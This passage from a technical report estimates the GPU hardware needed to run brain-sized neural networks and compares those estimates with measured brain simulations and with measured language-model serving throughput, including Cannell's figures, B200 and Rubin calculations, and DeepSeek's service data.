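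Cannell also estimated the cost of the research needed to find the right design. He supposed that 100 researchers had worked on image-recognition networks for 40 years and tested ten designs a year each, or 40,000 designs. He multiplied this by about 20 to get roughly a million trials for a human-level AI, each lasting ten simulated years. At 10 GPUs per copy, the trials would take 100 million GPU-years and cost $100 billion. If the work took five years, he reasoned, the developer would finish with enough GPUs to run about a million AIs. But 10 GPUs per copy assumes the smaller network, which he thought only borderline plausible. With the network he found more realistic, the research would cost $10 trillion, and the 20 million GPUs that a $100 billion budget would pay for over five years could run only 20,000 copies.

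In a later discussion of 2021 GPUs, Cannell estimated that 1,000 of them could run 1,000 copies of one brain-sized network. His earlier estimate was for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs and averaged 1,000 GPUs per copy. He also said that GPUs could realistically run 1,000 copies side by side, but not one copy 1,000 times faster.

### The calculation for a B200

The B200 is a data-centre GPU of the Blackwell generation. The datasheet for the DGX B200, a server with eight of these GPUs, lists 1,440 gigabytes of memory and 64 terabytes per second of bandwidth (NVIDIA, 2026), so each GPU has 180 gigabytes and 8 terabytes per second. Some tables list more memory, such as the 192 gigabytes in *NVIDIA Blackwell Deployments* from Exxact, which sells the hardware, but *NVIDIA B200* from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gives the usable amount as 180 gigabytes.

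The datasheet gives two arithmetic speeds for 8-bit numbers, 72 × 10¹⁵ and 36 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the eight chips together. The higher speed applies only if half the weights are zero in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. The lower speed applies to dense networks and equals 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. NVIDIA's product page for the same server shows only the higher figure.

At one byte per synapse, a B200 holds 180 billion synapse-equivalents, so a network of 10¹⁴ synapses needs 556 chips. Each chip can read its whole memory 44 times a second, and all the chips read at the same time, so the network can take up to 44 steps a second. One copy at that speed uses 8.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while the 556 chips can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁸. Using all of that capacity would therefore take 281 copies, or an average of just under two chips per copy.

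An operator must buy at least 556 chips to run one copy, but can then run 280 more on the same chips for little more than the cost of electricity. SemiAnalysis estimates that each chip draws 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the cluster draws a little under a megawatt, or 3.4 kilowatts per copy when full.

The average number of chips per copy also depends on how often the network must use each weight. At one step a second, each chip could do enough arithmetic for 22 copies. At 100 steps a second, each chip can read only 80 billion weights per step, so part of its memory goes unused. The minimum rises to 1,250 chips and the average to 4.4 chips per copy. Whether 44 steps a second is fast depends on what one step accomplishes. A language model that produced a token at each step would write around 33 words a second, much faster than people talk. For a simulation of spiking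 neurons, one step every 22 milliseconds would be too coarse to capture the timing of individual spikes.

A computer engineer who commented on Byrnes's article reached a similar minimum for older chips. He assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, updating 1,000 times a second, and calculated that 17 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do the arithmetic at their advertised speed. He raised this to 48 because real software would run much slower. But the 68 terabytes of weights needed 20 times as much memory as 48 cards had, so his final figure was 960 A100s, an earlier chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. These would cost about $24 million, not counting the other equipment. He did not account for memory bandwidth. An A100 can read its full memory only about 25 times a second, so a program that used every weight at every step would run at a fortieth of the speed he assumed.

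The memory argument in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* implies a minimum of one chip, since even Byrnes's revised limit of 100 gigabytes would fit on a single B200. The minimum of 556 chips applies only to a network with 10¹⁴ separate weights, which someone who accepts Byrnes's argument has no reason to build.

### The same calculation for Rubin

By late 2026, the newest GPU shipping in large numbers was Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. Nvidia sells it mainly in a rack of 72 GPUs called Vera Rubin NVL72. The platform brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026), published in November. In December, the Korean news article *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (Park, 2026) put shipments at more than 1,000 racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs.

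NVIDIA lists 288 gigabytes of memory per GPU, a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for dense 8-bit arithmetic. An earlier table, reproduced in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*, listed the bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second. The lower figure reduces the network's maximum speed from 76 steps per second to 67 but doesn't change how many chips it needs.

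Engineers can also store weights in 4 bits. NVIDIA claims that its 4-bit format uses about 1.8 times less memory than 8-bit storage and often lowers accuracy by less than 1%. The memory saving is slightly less than half because the format also stores scaling factors. NVIDIA's claim is about language models, but one study estimated that a synapse can store 4.7 bits, which is close to 4.

| For a network of 10¹⁴ weights | B200, 8-bit | Rubin, 8-bit | Rubin, 4-bit |
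|---|---|---|---|
| Dense arithmetic per chip, FLOP/s | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 35 × 10¹⁵ |
| Chips needed to hold the weights | 556 | 348 | 193 |
| Highest speed with full memory, steps per second | 44 | 67 | 67 |
| Copies needed to fill the arithmetic | 281 | 456 | 506 |
| Average chips per copy | 2.0 | 0.76 | 0.38 |

With 8-bit weights, a Rubin cluster needs five racks and runs more than one copy per chip, at a higher speed than the B200s. The average cost per copy falls faster than the minimum number of chips, because Rubin has nearly four times the B200's arithmetic speed but only 1.6 times its memory. An operator therefore needs to run more copies than on B200s to use the hardware fully.

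Some chips instead have very fast memory but very little of it. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* lists the Groq 3 LPU, a chip designed to run language models, with about 500 megabytes of memory and about 80 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The chip can read its whole memory about 160,000 times a second, but holding 10¹⁴ one-byte weights would take about 200,000 chips.

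Cannell made a similar comparison in 2015 with HICANN, a research chip that builds its synapses into the circuits. An area of HICANN circuitry as large as a GPU held a million synapses and could update them a million times a second. That matched the 10¹² updates per second he expected from a GPU, but the GPU could hold at least a thousand times as many synapses. IBM's TrueNorth fitted 256 million synapses into a chip about the size of a GPU, and ran them more slowly. Such designs save energy and can run a small network very fast, but the smallest cluster that can run a brain-sized network is much larger.

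### Memory for each copy's working state

The averages in the table leave out each copy's working state, such as the current voltage of every simulated neuron or a language model's record of the text so far. A cluster of 556 B200s whose memory is full of weights has no room for this state.

For a network with the brain's 86 billion neurons, storing one four-byte number per neuron takes 344 gigabytes per copy, or nearly two B200s. With 281 copies, this working state needs almost as much memory in total as the weights, so the cluster grows to about 1,090 chips and the average doubles to 3.9 chips per copy. Running ten times as many copies shares the weights among more copies and lowers the average to 2.1, but it can't fall below the 1.9 chips needed to hold each copy's state. On Rubin, the state takes 1.2 chips per copy, more than the 0.76 needed for the arithmetic.

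The memory needed for working state lowers the estimates most for slow networks. At one step per second, a B200 can do the arithmetic for 22 copies, but they fit in its memory only if each has a working state of less than 8 gigabytes. If each needs 344 gigabytes, a B200 has room for about half a copy. Arithmetic speed alone therefore can't show that a chip can run many copies. The memory limit depends on the network's design, since an artificial network with far fewer units than the brain has neurons could have a much smaller state.

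### Links between chips

A brain-sized network on hundreds of chips must also pass signals between them, over links much slower than the chips' memory. SemiAnalysis gives a speed of 900 gigabytes per second for NVLink, which connects a B200 to the other GPUs in its group. In the DGX B200, that group is a single server of eight GPUs. Traffic to other servers goes through a network adapter at up to 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second for each GPU, 160 times slower than the chip's own memory.

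Suppose the 556 chips simulate 86 billion neurons, and every neuron sends a one-byte output at each step. With 281 copies at 44 steps a second, each chip produces 1.9 terabytes of outputs per second. Sending every output to just one other chip would exceed what NVLink can carry. Sending a single bit to show whether a neuron has spiked cuts the traffic to 240 gigabytes per second, which NVLink can carry but is about five times too much for the network between servers. Most of the brain's connections are local, so a careful layout would reduce this traffic by keeping many signals on one chip.

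An ordinary layered network has far fewer outputs to send between chips, but each layer must wait for the one before. If 10¹⁴ weights form 100 layers, each with a million inputs and a million outputs, the network produces only 100 million outputs at each step. The operator could give each layer its own group of five or six chips. Each chip would then receive only about 12 gigabytes per second, well within the capacity of the connections between chips. But every copy would have to pass through all 100 groups in turn, spending about 22 milliseconds at each, so one step would take more than two seconds. Keeping all the groups busy would also require 28,000 copies.

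Alternatively, the operator could split every layer across all 556 chips. In principle this brings the speed back to 44 steps a second, but in the simplest arrangement each chip must receive the outputs of every layer for all 281 copies, or about 1.25 terabytes per second. Dividing the tables of weights more efficiently can reduce this traffic, although some delay remains after each layer. Rubin's larger groups of GPUs also help, because NVLink connects all 72 GPUs in a rack at 3 terabytes per second each, counting both directions. A brain-sized network would occupy only five racks. Between racks, each GPU has 0.45 terabytes per second, about a fortieth of its memory bandwidth.

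### Sparse wiring

The calculation so far leaves out the zeros that Cannell says a dense table of the brain's wiring would contain. Including them, at ten entries per synapse, raises the minimum to 5,560 B200s and the average at 44 steps a second to about 20 B200s per copy. In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he adds that the cerebellum would need even more hardware per synapse because its wiring is sparser. The chips can skip zeros, but this hardly helps because the zeros must follow a regular pattern and skipping them at most doubles the speed.

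A program could instead keep a list of each neuron's outgoing synapses and read it only when the neuron spikes. At three bytes per synapse, one for the weight and two for the address, the lists fill the memory of about 1,040 Rubins. If neurons spike once a second on average, one copy reads 3 × 10¹⁴ bytes per second, which takes the memory bandwidth of 16 Rubins. The copies share almost none of these reads, so the whole cluster can run about 67 copies.

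Sixteen chips per copy is 20 times as many as a dense network needs on the same hardware. Processing the dense table with all its zeros every millisecond would take even more, about 114 Rubins per copy. The program that follows lists also can't use most of the chip's arithmetic capacity, because it runs at Rubin's ordinary 32-bit speed of 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of its speed on dense 8-bit tables. One or two Rubins per copy would still be enough for the arithmetic, so bandwidth remains the limit even if the program wastes no bandwidth.

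### Copies that learn separately

Batching stops working if each copy changes its own weights as it learns. Each copy then needs its own 100 terabytes of memory, so the average number of GPUs per copy rises to the minimum needed to hold one copy. This number rises from two to 556 with B200s, and from 0.76 to 348 with Rubin GPUs, a more than 450-fold increase. Most of the arithmetic circuits would be idle, and a cheaper chip with the same memory would run such a copy just as fast.

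This effect is larger than any of the others, so it matters how much of a copy's learning has to be private. The copies could share most of their weights and store only the differences. If 1% of the weights differ, each copy adds one terabyte, which fills the memory of 5.6 B200s. If about 0.36% differ, storing the private weights takes as much hardware as the arithmetic. A copy that spends years in one job might well need to change more than that, though nobody knows how much of a brain-sized network would have to change for a given amount of learning. Some learning can also stay in the working state, as when a language model uses information from earlier in a conversation without changing its weights.

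Cannell suggested that the copies could learn together by adding what each one learned to a single shared set of weights. He thought this would make a population of AIs more effective than a human organisation of the same size, because people can't merge what they have learned. Shared learning keeps the cost near two chips per copy, apart from the computation needed to update the weights. But the copies would remain versions of one mind, so an employer who wanted a copy to learn confidential information, or to specialise in ways that would make the others worse at their work, would have to pay for separate weights.

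### Whether software efficiency can keep doubling

In 2015 Cannell estimated that *B*, the software's efficiency, was about 1 and roughly doubling every year. At that rate it would reach about 2,000 by 2026, which is impossible for dense arithmetic. At two FLOP per update, *B* can't exceed 0.5 even if the chip runs at its peak rate. Engineers usually measure utilisation instead, the share of the chip's peak arithmetic that does useful work, which can't exceed 1.

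Software had some room to improve in 2015, because Cannell's figure of 10¹² FLOP/s for a high-end GPU was low. The Tesla K80, a data-centre card of the period, had a peak speed of 8.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At two FLOP per update, software that achieved 10¹² updates per second used less than a quarter of that peak. Better programs could have doubled the update rate twice, but they could not have kept doubling it every year for a decade.

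With only one copy running, however, efficiency has fallen. Cannell's card had a *B* of 0.05, while the same calculation gives about 0.002 for a cluster of B200s and 0.001 for Rubin, because arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth. Better software can't recover this loss as long as the program has to read every weight at each step.

Better software can still make the same chip much more productive. NVIDIA attributes a fivefold fall in the cost of running the language model GPT-OSS-120B on Blackwell chips to software improvements since their launch. That is possible if the early software fell well short of the hardware's limits, or if later versions did less work per token. Cannell's first figure of 10 billion synapses per GPU also included "compressed/shared" ones, so a single stored weight could represent many synapses. Such shortcuts can make *B* appear to be above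 1, because *N* then includes connections that the chip never calculates separately. The hundredfold saving he hoped for, from 10¹⁵ operations per second to 10¹³, would likewise have to come from networks that need fewer synapse updates to do the same work.

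## Measured brain simulations on GPUs

Neuroscientists have run large networks of spiking neurons on GPUs, and their measurements show how far real programs fall short of a chip's specifications. Most of these networks use simple integrate-and-fire neurons. Researchers usually report speed as a real-time factor, the computing time divided by the biological time simulated. At a factor of 15, one second of brain activity takes 15 seconds to compute. Dividing the number of synapses per chip by this factor gives a rough estimate of how many synapses each chip could run in real time.

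### One model of monkey cortex on two kinds of hardware

A model of the macaque visual cortex is a useful test because two groups have run it on different hardware. The model covers 32 areas and represents each by a square millimetre of cortex at its natural density. In total, it has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses.

In 2021 James Knight and Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex ran the model on a single TITAN RTX, a graphics card for desktop computers. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, less than one byte for each synapse, so they didn't store the synapses. The model's connections are random within certain statistical rules, and a random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Each time a neuron fired, the program regenerated that neuron's connections from the seed, delivered the spike and discarded them. According to NVIDIA's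 *Researchers Demo ‘Almost-Unlimited Size’ Brain Simulations Using GPUs*, simulating one second of biological time took 7.7 minutes in the model's ground state and 8.4 minutes in its resting state. That was 35% less time than an earlier run on a supercomputer.

The claim of almost unlimited size applies only to synapses. The card must still store the state of every neuron, which would take about 344 gigabytes for a whole brain. Speed is an even greater obstacle, because at the same rate one card would take about 24 days to simulate one second of a network with 10¹⁴ synapses.

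*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports running the same model on 32 Nvidia V100 chips, with one cortical area on each and every synapse stored. In a state that imitates the resting activity of lightly anaesthetised monkeys, each second of activity took an average of 15.0 seconds to simulate over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds. The 32 chips were about 34 times as fast as the single TITAN RTX. Each V100 held 756 million synapses, equivalent to 50 million synapses per chip in real time. The figure for the TITAN RTX is 48 million in the resting state and 52 million in the ground state.

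These figures are so close partly by coincidence. The TITAN RTX had to regenerate its connections but didn't have to send spikes to other chips, while the V100s stored their connections but spent part of their time exchanging spikes. Golosio and colleagues also tried the model on A100s, which are newer and had four times as much memory, but 32 A100s ran it at about the same speed as 32 V100s. Fitting the model onto eight A100s made it slower. Putting four GPUs in each server, where they could communicate over faster links, brought no major gain either, because traffic between servers still limited the speed.

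### A network with 86 billion neurons

A group at Fudan University has run a much larger network, with as many neurons as the human brain. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each. The group divided the brain into small cubes and used brain scans to estimate how likely neurons in one cube were to connect to neurons in another. The program then drew individual connections at random from these probabilities.

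When the neurons fired seven times a second on average, the real-time factor was 65. Each GPU had 3.4 billion synapses, which works out to 52 million synapses per GPU in real time, close to the results for the macaque model. But the Fudan network has only about 560 synapses per neuron, compared with almost 5,900 in the macaque model. It also advances in steps of one millisecond, while the macaque simulation on V100s uses steps of a tenth of a millisecond and so has to update each neuron ten times as often.

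There is also some doubt about whether the Fudan group stored every synapse individually. Lu and colleagues describe tables that list each synapse's source neuron, type and weight, but Golosio and colleagues write that the Fudan software runs without storing information about individual synapses. The memory figures lend some support to Golosio and colleagues' account. The GPUs had 224 terabytes of memory in total, or 37.5 bits for each of the 47.8 trillion synapses. The address of the source neuron alone takes 37 bits, which leaves almost no room for the weight unless the program compressed its tables.

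The number of synapses is also hard to reproduce. Lu and colleagues report giving each neuron 1,000 inputs in the cortex and the regions beneath it, and 100 in the brainstem and cerebellum. They put a real cerebellum at 69 billion neurons. If the model has the same proportions, it has about 24 trillion synapses, half the reported total. The tables would then fit in memory, but the real-time figure per chip would halve. The full run may have used more connections than the published settings imply.

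### Two million GPUs for one brain

The table compares the GPU simulations with a larger one on ordinary processors, described below. The real-time figures per chip were calculated by division rather than measured.

| Simulation | Hardware | Neurons | Synapses | Real-time factor | Synapses per chip in real time | Individual synapses stored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual cortex, Knight and Nowotny | 1 TITAN RTX | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 504 (resting state) | 4.8 × 10⁷ | No, regenerated |
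| Macaque visual cortex, Golosio and colleagues | 32 V100s | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 15 | 5.0 × 10⁷ | Yes |
| Digital Twin Brain, Lu and colleagues | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 | 5.2 × 10⁷ | Disputed |
| Random network, Golosio and colleagues | 1,024 A100s | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Plotted without a stated value | – | Yes |
| CerebroSim | 18,432 servers without GPUs | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not stated | – | The software can regenerate them |

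At 5 × 10⁷ synapses per chip, running 10¹⁴ synapses in real time would take two million GPUs of these older types. The brain probably has 2–3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which would take four to six million.

This calculation assumes that speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, which is doubtful at this scale. If the network were spread over two million GPUs, each chip would hold only 50 million synapses and 43,000 neurons. A single spike might have to reach hundreds of other chips, and every chip would have to finish its share of each step within a millisecond or less. In the simulation on ordinary processors, doubling the number of servers to 18,432 reduced the parallel efficiency of a half-brain network from 93% to 71%, because the program could no longer fully overlap communication with computation. With the same software, two million chips might not reach real time.

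The calculation also assumes similar firing rates. The neurons in the Fudan simulation fired seven times a second, while the brain's average is probably closer to one. When the group raised the rate from 7 to 15 spikes per second, the real-time factor rose only from 65 to 78.8, and at 30 it was 118.8. Much of the computing time therefore goes to work that the program does at every step, regardless of how many neurons fire. Extending a straight line through the two lowest points gives a factor of about 55 at one spike per second, only 16% lower than at seven.

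By the previous section's calculation, 16 of Nvidia's Rubin chips have enough memory bandwidth to run 10¹⁴ synapses with a program that skips idle ones. Two million chips is about 120,000 times as many. Rubin reads its memory 19 times as fast as the Fudan GPUs, and the calculation assumed one spike per second instead of seven, which together account for a factor of about 130. The remaining factor of about 900 comes from comparing a hypothetical program that uses all of a chip's memory bandwidth with one that researchers have run.

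A single Fudan GPU had the same gap. Its 3.4 billion synapses carried about 24 billion synaptic events per biological second. At three bytes per event, the GPU had to read 72 gigabytes, which would take 0.07 seconds at its advertised bandwidth of one terabyte per second, but the simulation took 65 seconds.

### Scattered memory and small messages

Almost none of this time is spent on multiplication. When a neuron fires, the program looks up which chips hold its targets and sends each chip a message. The receiving chip finds the neuron's list of local synapses and adds each synapse's weight to the input of its target neuron. The addition is trivial, but the target neurons are slow to reach because they are scattered across the chip's memory.

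GPUs read memory in blocks and are fastest when neighbouring circuits need neighbouring data. A program that needs only a few bytes from each block wastes most of what it reads. Lu and colleagues give this as the reason their GPUs ran far below their theoretical speed. Adding up incoming spikes ran at 2 to 3 billion FLOP/s on each GPU, about 0.03% of the possible 9 trillion. Updating the neurons' voltages, which is more orderly work, ran at 54 billion FLOP/s.

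The program also has to stop parallel threads (sequences of instructions) from overwriting each other's results. Two spikes can reach the same neuron at once, and if two threads both read its old input and add to it, one of the additions is lost. Programmers often prevent this by locking a value while one thread uses it, which makes the others wait. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each thread its own group of neurons, so that no two threads write to the same place.

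Communication between computers is inefficient for a similar reason. Feng and colleagues ran their network on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, and found that messages about spikes averaged 357 bytes. Network links approach full speed only when messages are several thousand bytes long, and messages this short would use only about 4% of the links' capacity. Each process also had to send messages to an average of 19,000 others.

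The program can avoid part of this overhead. A spike takes time to travel through the brain, an average of 76 time steps in the LineShine model, so the program can send a message early, when the network is free, and deliver it at the correct step without changing the result. It can also bundle messages going in the same direction. With these methods, the whole program ran 59% to 262% faster than with standard communication software.

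The network's wiring also affects how fast the simulation runs. Lu and colleagues tested an artificial network in which each cube connected to only two neighbours, and it ran much faster than one based on real brain scans. Some regions of real brains are also much busier than others, so some GPUs finish late. In one test, the slowest GPU took about 1.6 times as long as the average, and the others had to wait for it.

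Results from the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer without GPUs, show how much the software and the simulated network's wiring can change the speed. Lu and colleagues list a 2014 run of 11.1 trillion synapses on 82,944 of its processors that was about 2,480 times slower than real time. In 2019 another group ran 24.5 trillion synapses on 63,504 processors, 322 times slower than real time. Adjusted for the slowdown, the number of synapses per processor rose from 54,000 to 1.2 million, a 22-fold increase on the same hardware. Some of the increase came from an easier network, because the later model connected neurons according to distance and the earlier one also had synapses that changed with activity. Even so, the figure of 5 × 10⁷ for GPUs shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of the chips.

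### What has run and what remains a projection

After the macaque model, Golosio and colleagues tested how large a network their software could simulate. They used a random network whose neurons fired about eight times a second, and put 225,000 neurons and 2.53 billion synapses on each A100. The largest network ran on 1,024 GPUs and had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, with each synapse again stored individually in memory.

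These runs are better evidence about memory than about speed. Each A100 had 64 gigabytes of memory, or 25 bytes per synapse. In a denser version of the test, with 3.8 billion synapses on each GPU, this fell to 17 bytes. The memory has to hold both the connections and the maps each GPU uses to process spikes from other GPUs. If each synapse needs 17 to 25 bytes, instead of the three assumed in the previous section, storing 10¹⁴ synapses takes at least 6,000 to 9,000 Rubin chips, roughly, instead of 1,040.

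For networks that needed more than 1,024 GPUs, the researchers only made estimates. They had four GPUs build their share of a larger network, as if the other GPUs were present, and measured how much memory and time this took. No neuron fired in these tests, so they couldn't measure how fast a larger network would run. They estimated that all 13,824 GPUs of Leonardo, the Italian supercomputer they were using, could hold 35 trillion synapses. The largest network they considered fitted only if the program kept much of the routing information in the computers' ordinary memory, and this was the slowest arrangement.

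From these results, Golosio and colleagues projected that JUPITER, a larger supercomputer at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, could simulate 20 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. The human cortex has about as many neurons and somewhat more synapses. JUPITER has about 24,000 GPUs, so each would need to hold 4.2 billion synapses, which is plausible because they have more memory than Leonardo's GPUs. If each could also simulate 5 × 10⁷ synapses in real time, the network would run about 80 times slower than a brain.

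The press has reported this projection as something the team had already done. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, writes that the researchers "demonstrated" that such a network could be scaled up and run on JUPITER, although his headline describes them as still preparing. The paper reports no run on that machine. Feng and colleagues don't mention one either in their September 2026 survey of the largest simulations, which lists the Fudan network and a model of mouse cortex as the current frontier. The team may have done a run that it had not yet published, but the figure of 10¹⁴ synapses on JUPITER should count as a projection until someone publishes a measurement.

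Feng and colleagues report running a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 LineShine servers, each with two 304-core processors. The simulation ran at 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of the servers' theoretical peak. Its main phase took nearly 49 minutes of computation, but they don't state how much biological time this covered. If it was ten seconds, the real-time factor would be about 300, and if it was one second, about 3,000. The run shows that existing computers can hold and process a network with 10¹⁴ synapses, but not how far they are from doing so in real time.

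### More detailed neurons and specialised chips

Simulations need far more hardware when they include more biological detail. In 2025 a group used Fugaku, another Japanese supercomputer, to simulate the whole mouse cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The network has about as many synapses as the macaque model that Knight and Nowotny ran on one graphics card, but it needed 145,728 servers, each handling only 62 neurons. Models of this kind represent the branches of each neuron and calculate the voltage along them. This requires solving many equations at every step, so arithmetic matters much more than it does for simple neurons.

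Chip designers have tried to solve the communication problem with hardware made for spikes. SpiNNaker 2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, has 152 small processors on each chip and a network designed for very short messages. Intel's Loihi 2 keeps its synapses in memory next to the circuits that use them. Intel says its largest Loihi system, the 1,152-chip Hala Point, has a capacity of 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is 111 million synapses per chip, about twice the real-time figure for GPUs. Intel claims the full system can run up to 20 times faster than real time.

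By these figures, 10¹⁴ synapses would fill about 900,000 Loihi 2 chips, which is not far below the two million GPUs needed otherwise. The power saving is much larger. Hala Point uses at most 2.6 kilowatts, so enough systems for 10¹⁴ synapses would draw about 2 megawatts, while two million V100s at around 300 watts each would draw 600 megawatts. However, Intel's numbers give the system's maximum capacity, and a model with the brain's irregular wiring might not fill it. The extra speed doesn't reduce the number of chips, because each chip has room for only its own synapses.

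Some regions of the brain, such as the cerebellum, are easier to simulate. The cerebellum has very regular wiring and, by Lu and colleagues' estimate, an average of only 85 synapses per neuron. They cite a model of a cat's cerebellum with a billion neurons that ran slightly faster than real time on 1,280 specialised processors. If the model had the same average, each processor ran about 85 million synapses in real time, close to the figures for GPUs.

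### Why a brain-sized network lacks a brain's abilities

None of these networks can think, see or talk. Their creators know roughly how many neurons each region has and how strongly the regions are connected, but nobody has mapped the individual connections in a human brain, so the programs use random numbers instead. In the LineShine model, for example, Feng and colleagues drew the strength of each synapse from a bell-shaped distribution. What a person has learned depends on which synapses are strong, so a network with random strengths contains none of that learning.

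These networks also can't learn what is missing. The LineShine model's synapses are fixed because Feng and colleagues think too little is known about how synapses change across the whole brain to model it reliably. The GPU version of the random network that Golosio and colleagues used also has fixed synapses. A network that learned would have to update its weights as well as read them, so these simulations probably understate the hardware needed to run a working brain.

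The Fudan group comes closest to claiming that its network performs a mental task. A volunteer in a brain scanner looked at 18 pleasant pictures and rated how each one made them feel. Lu and colleagues adjusted their simulation to match the scans, then used its activity to predict the ratings. The predicted and actual ratings had a correlation of 0.655. But the simulation did not receive the pictures as input. The researchers drove its visual cortex and two other regions with currents fitted to the volunteer's scans, so the input already contained information about each response. They also trained the formula that turned activity into ratings on the real brain's data. The result shows that activity can spread through the network fairly realistically, but not that the network can evaluate a picture.

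Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich project, told *New Scientist* that large networks can do qualitatively different things from small ones, as Tangermann reports. Neuroscientists also have a good reason to want full-scale simulations because a small simulated patch of cortex lacks most of its normal inputs. Nowotny told the magazine that scientists can build simulations as large as a brain but can't simulate the brain itself.

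Randomness also lets these networks run on less hardware than a brain with real memories would need. Knight and Nowotny could fit 24.2 billion synapses on one card because a short formula could reproduce all of them. Feng and colleagues used the same method in a test on part of their model and cut memory use to 22% of the original. No such formula exists for weights a network has learned from experience, so a computer would have to store them, individually or in a compressed form that keeps what matters.

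## Measured throughput of language models on GPUs

Language models suit GPUs far better than simulated brains do. Their weights form dense tables that a chip can read in order, and thousands of users can share one stored copy. Operators pay for every GPU-hour, so they carefully measure how many tokens each chip processes. Many published measurements are for DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Stronger models have appeared since, but DeepSeek published the weights and described how it runs the model, and other groups have repeated the work on different chips.

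### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A chip handles each request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the user's prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together, fetching each weight once and using it thousands of times. Prefill speed therefore depends mostly on how fast the chip can do arithmetic.

In the second phase, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time and must finish each token before starting the next. With a single user, memory bandwidth limits throughput, so operators batch requests from many users.

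Each user's working state, called the KV cache, limits how many users a chip can serve at once. The model has to take account of all the earlier tokens to write the next one, so the chip saves some intermediate results for each earlier token, known as keys and values, to avoid calculating them again. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and the chip must read it at every step.

The size of the cache depends heavily on the model's design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes per token of conversation, while DeepSeek's design compresses this to 70 kilobytes. A 5,000-token conversation therefore takes up 2.6 gigabytes with Meta's model and 0.35 gigabytes with DeepSeek's. At 100,000 tokens, a plausible length for an AI that works on one job for hours, even the compressed cache takes up 7 gigabytes.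 An 80-gigabyte GPU could hold 11 caches of that size if it stored nothing else.

DeepSeek-R1 also saves arithmetic by using only some of its weights for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Most of its layers have 256 blocks of weights, called experts, plus one that every token uses. A small routing calculation picks eight of the 256 for each token. Of the model's 671 billion weights, 37 billion are active for each token, about one in 18. LLaMA-3.1 405B is dense, meaning that it uses all 405 billion weights for every token.

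However, a mixture of experts needs many more users to keep the chips busy. With 100 users writing at once, each expert gets only three tokens per step on average, and the chip has to fetch the expert's weights to process those three. DeepSeek solves this by spreading the experts over 144 GPUs and sending the tokens of all the users on those GPUs to the ones that hold the right experts.

### One day of DeepSeek's service

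*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) is an English version of the figures DeepSeek published for its whole service over 24 hours in February 2025. The service ran R1 and V3, which have the same structure, on an average of 1,814 Nvidia H800s. It did most of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers but used 16 bits for the attention calculation, which reads the KV cache. Over the 24 hours, it read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. For 56% of the tokens it read, it had saved the KV cache from an earlier request and could skip the arithmetic.

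The company uses separate groups of GPUs for the two phases. Each eight-GPU server in the writing group wrote about 14,800 tokens per second, a figure that Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* also reports. That is 1,850 tokens per second per GPU, and each user received 20 to 22, so each GPU was serving about 88 conversations. Their KV caches averaged 4,989 tokens each and together took up 31 of the GPU's 80 gigabytes. A group of 144 GPUs handled nearly 12,700 conversations at once, which gave each expert about 400 tokens per step.

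The daily total of 168 billion tokens comes to 1,072 per second for every GPU in the service, including those that only read prompts. That is about 51 simultaneous answers per GPU, or roughly 93,000 across the service. These figures are averages over the day, and DeepSeek lent some of its servers to researchers at night, when fewer people were using the service.

Other groups have reached similar speeds. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by LMSYS, the group behind the serving software SGLang, reports about 2,800 written tokens per second per H100 with prompts of 2,000 tokens. The open-source project vLLM reports 2,200 for the H200, which has more memory. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports 2,400 for Huawei's Ascend 910C. These were mostly tests under favourable conditions, but none differs from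 DeepSeek's working service by more than about 50%.

### Benchmarks on newer racks

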